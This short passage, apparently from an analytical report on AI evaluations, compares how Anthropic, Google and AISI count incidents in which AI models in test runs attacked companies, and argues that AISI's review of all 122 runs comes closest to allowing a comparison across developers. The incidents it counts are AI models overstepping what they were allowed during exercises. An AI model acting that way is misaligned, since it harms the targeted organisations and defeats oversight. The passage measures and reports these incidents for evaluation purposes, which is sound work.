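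The units also differ. Anthropic counts four incidents in seven runs, four of which attacked the same company in the same exercise. Google counts three companies, and AISI counts 19 actions in ten runs. To compare developers, an analyst would need the number of runs in each environment, the share of runs searched, the search method and a common definition of an incident. AISI's figures come closest to allowing this comparison, because it reviewed all 122 runs in one investigation, regardless of which developer had made the model.
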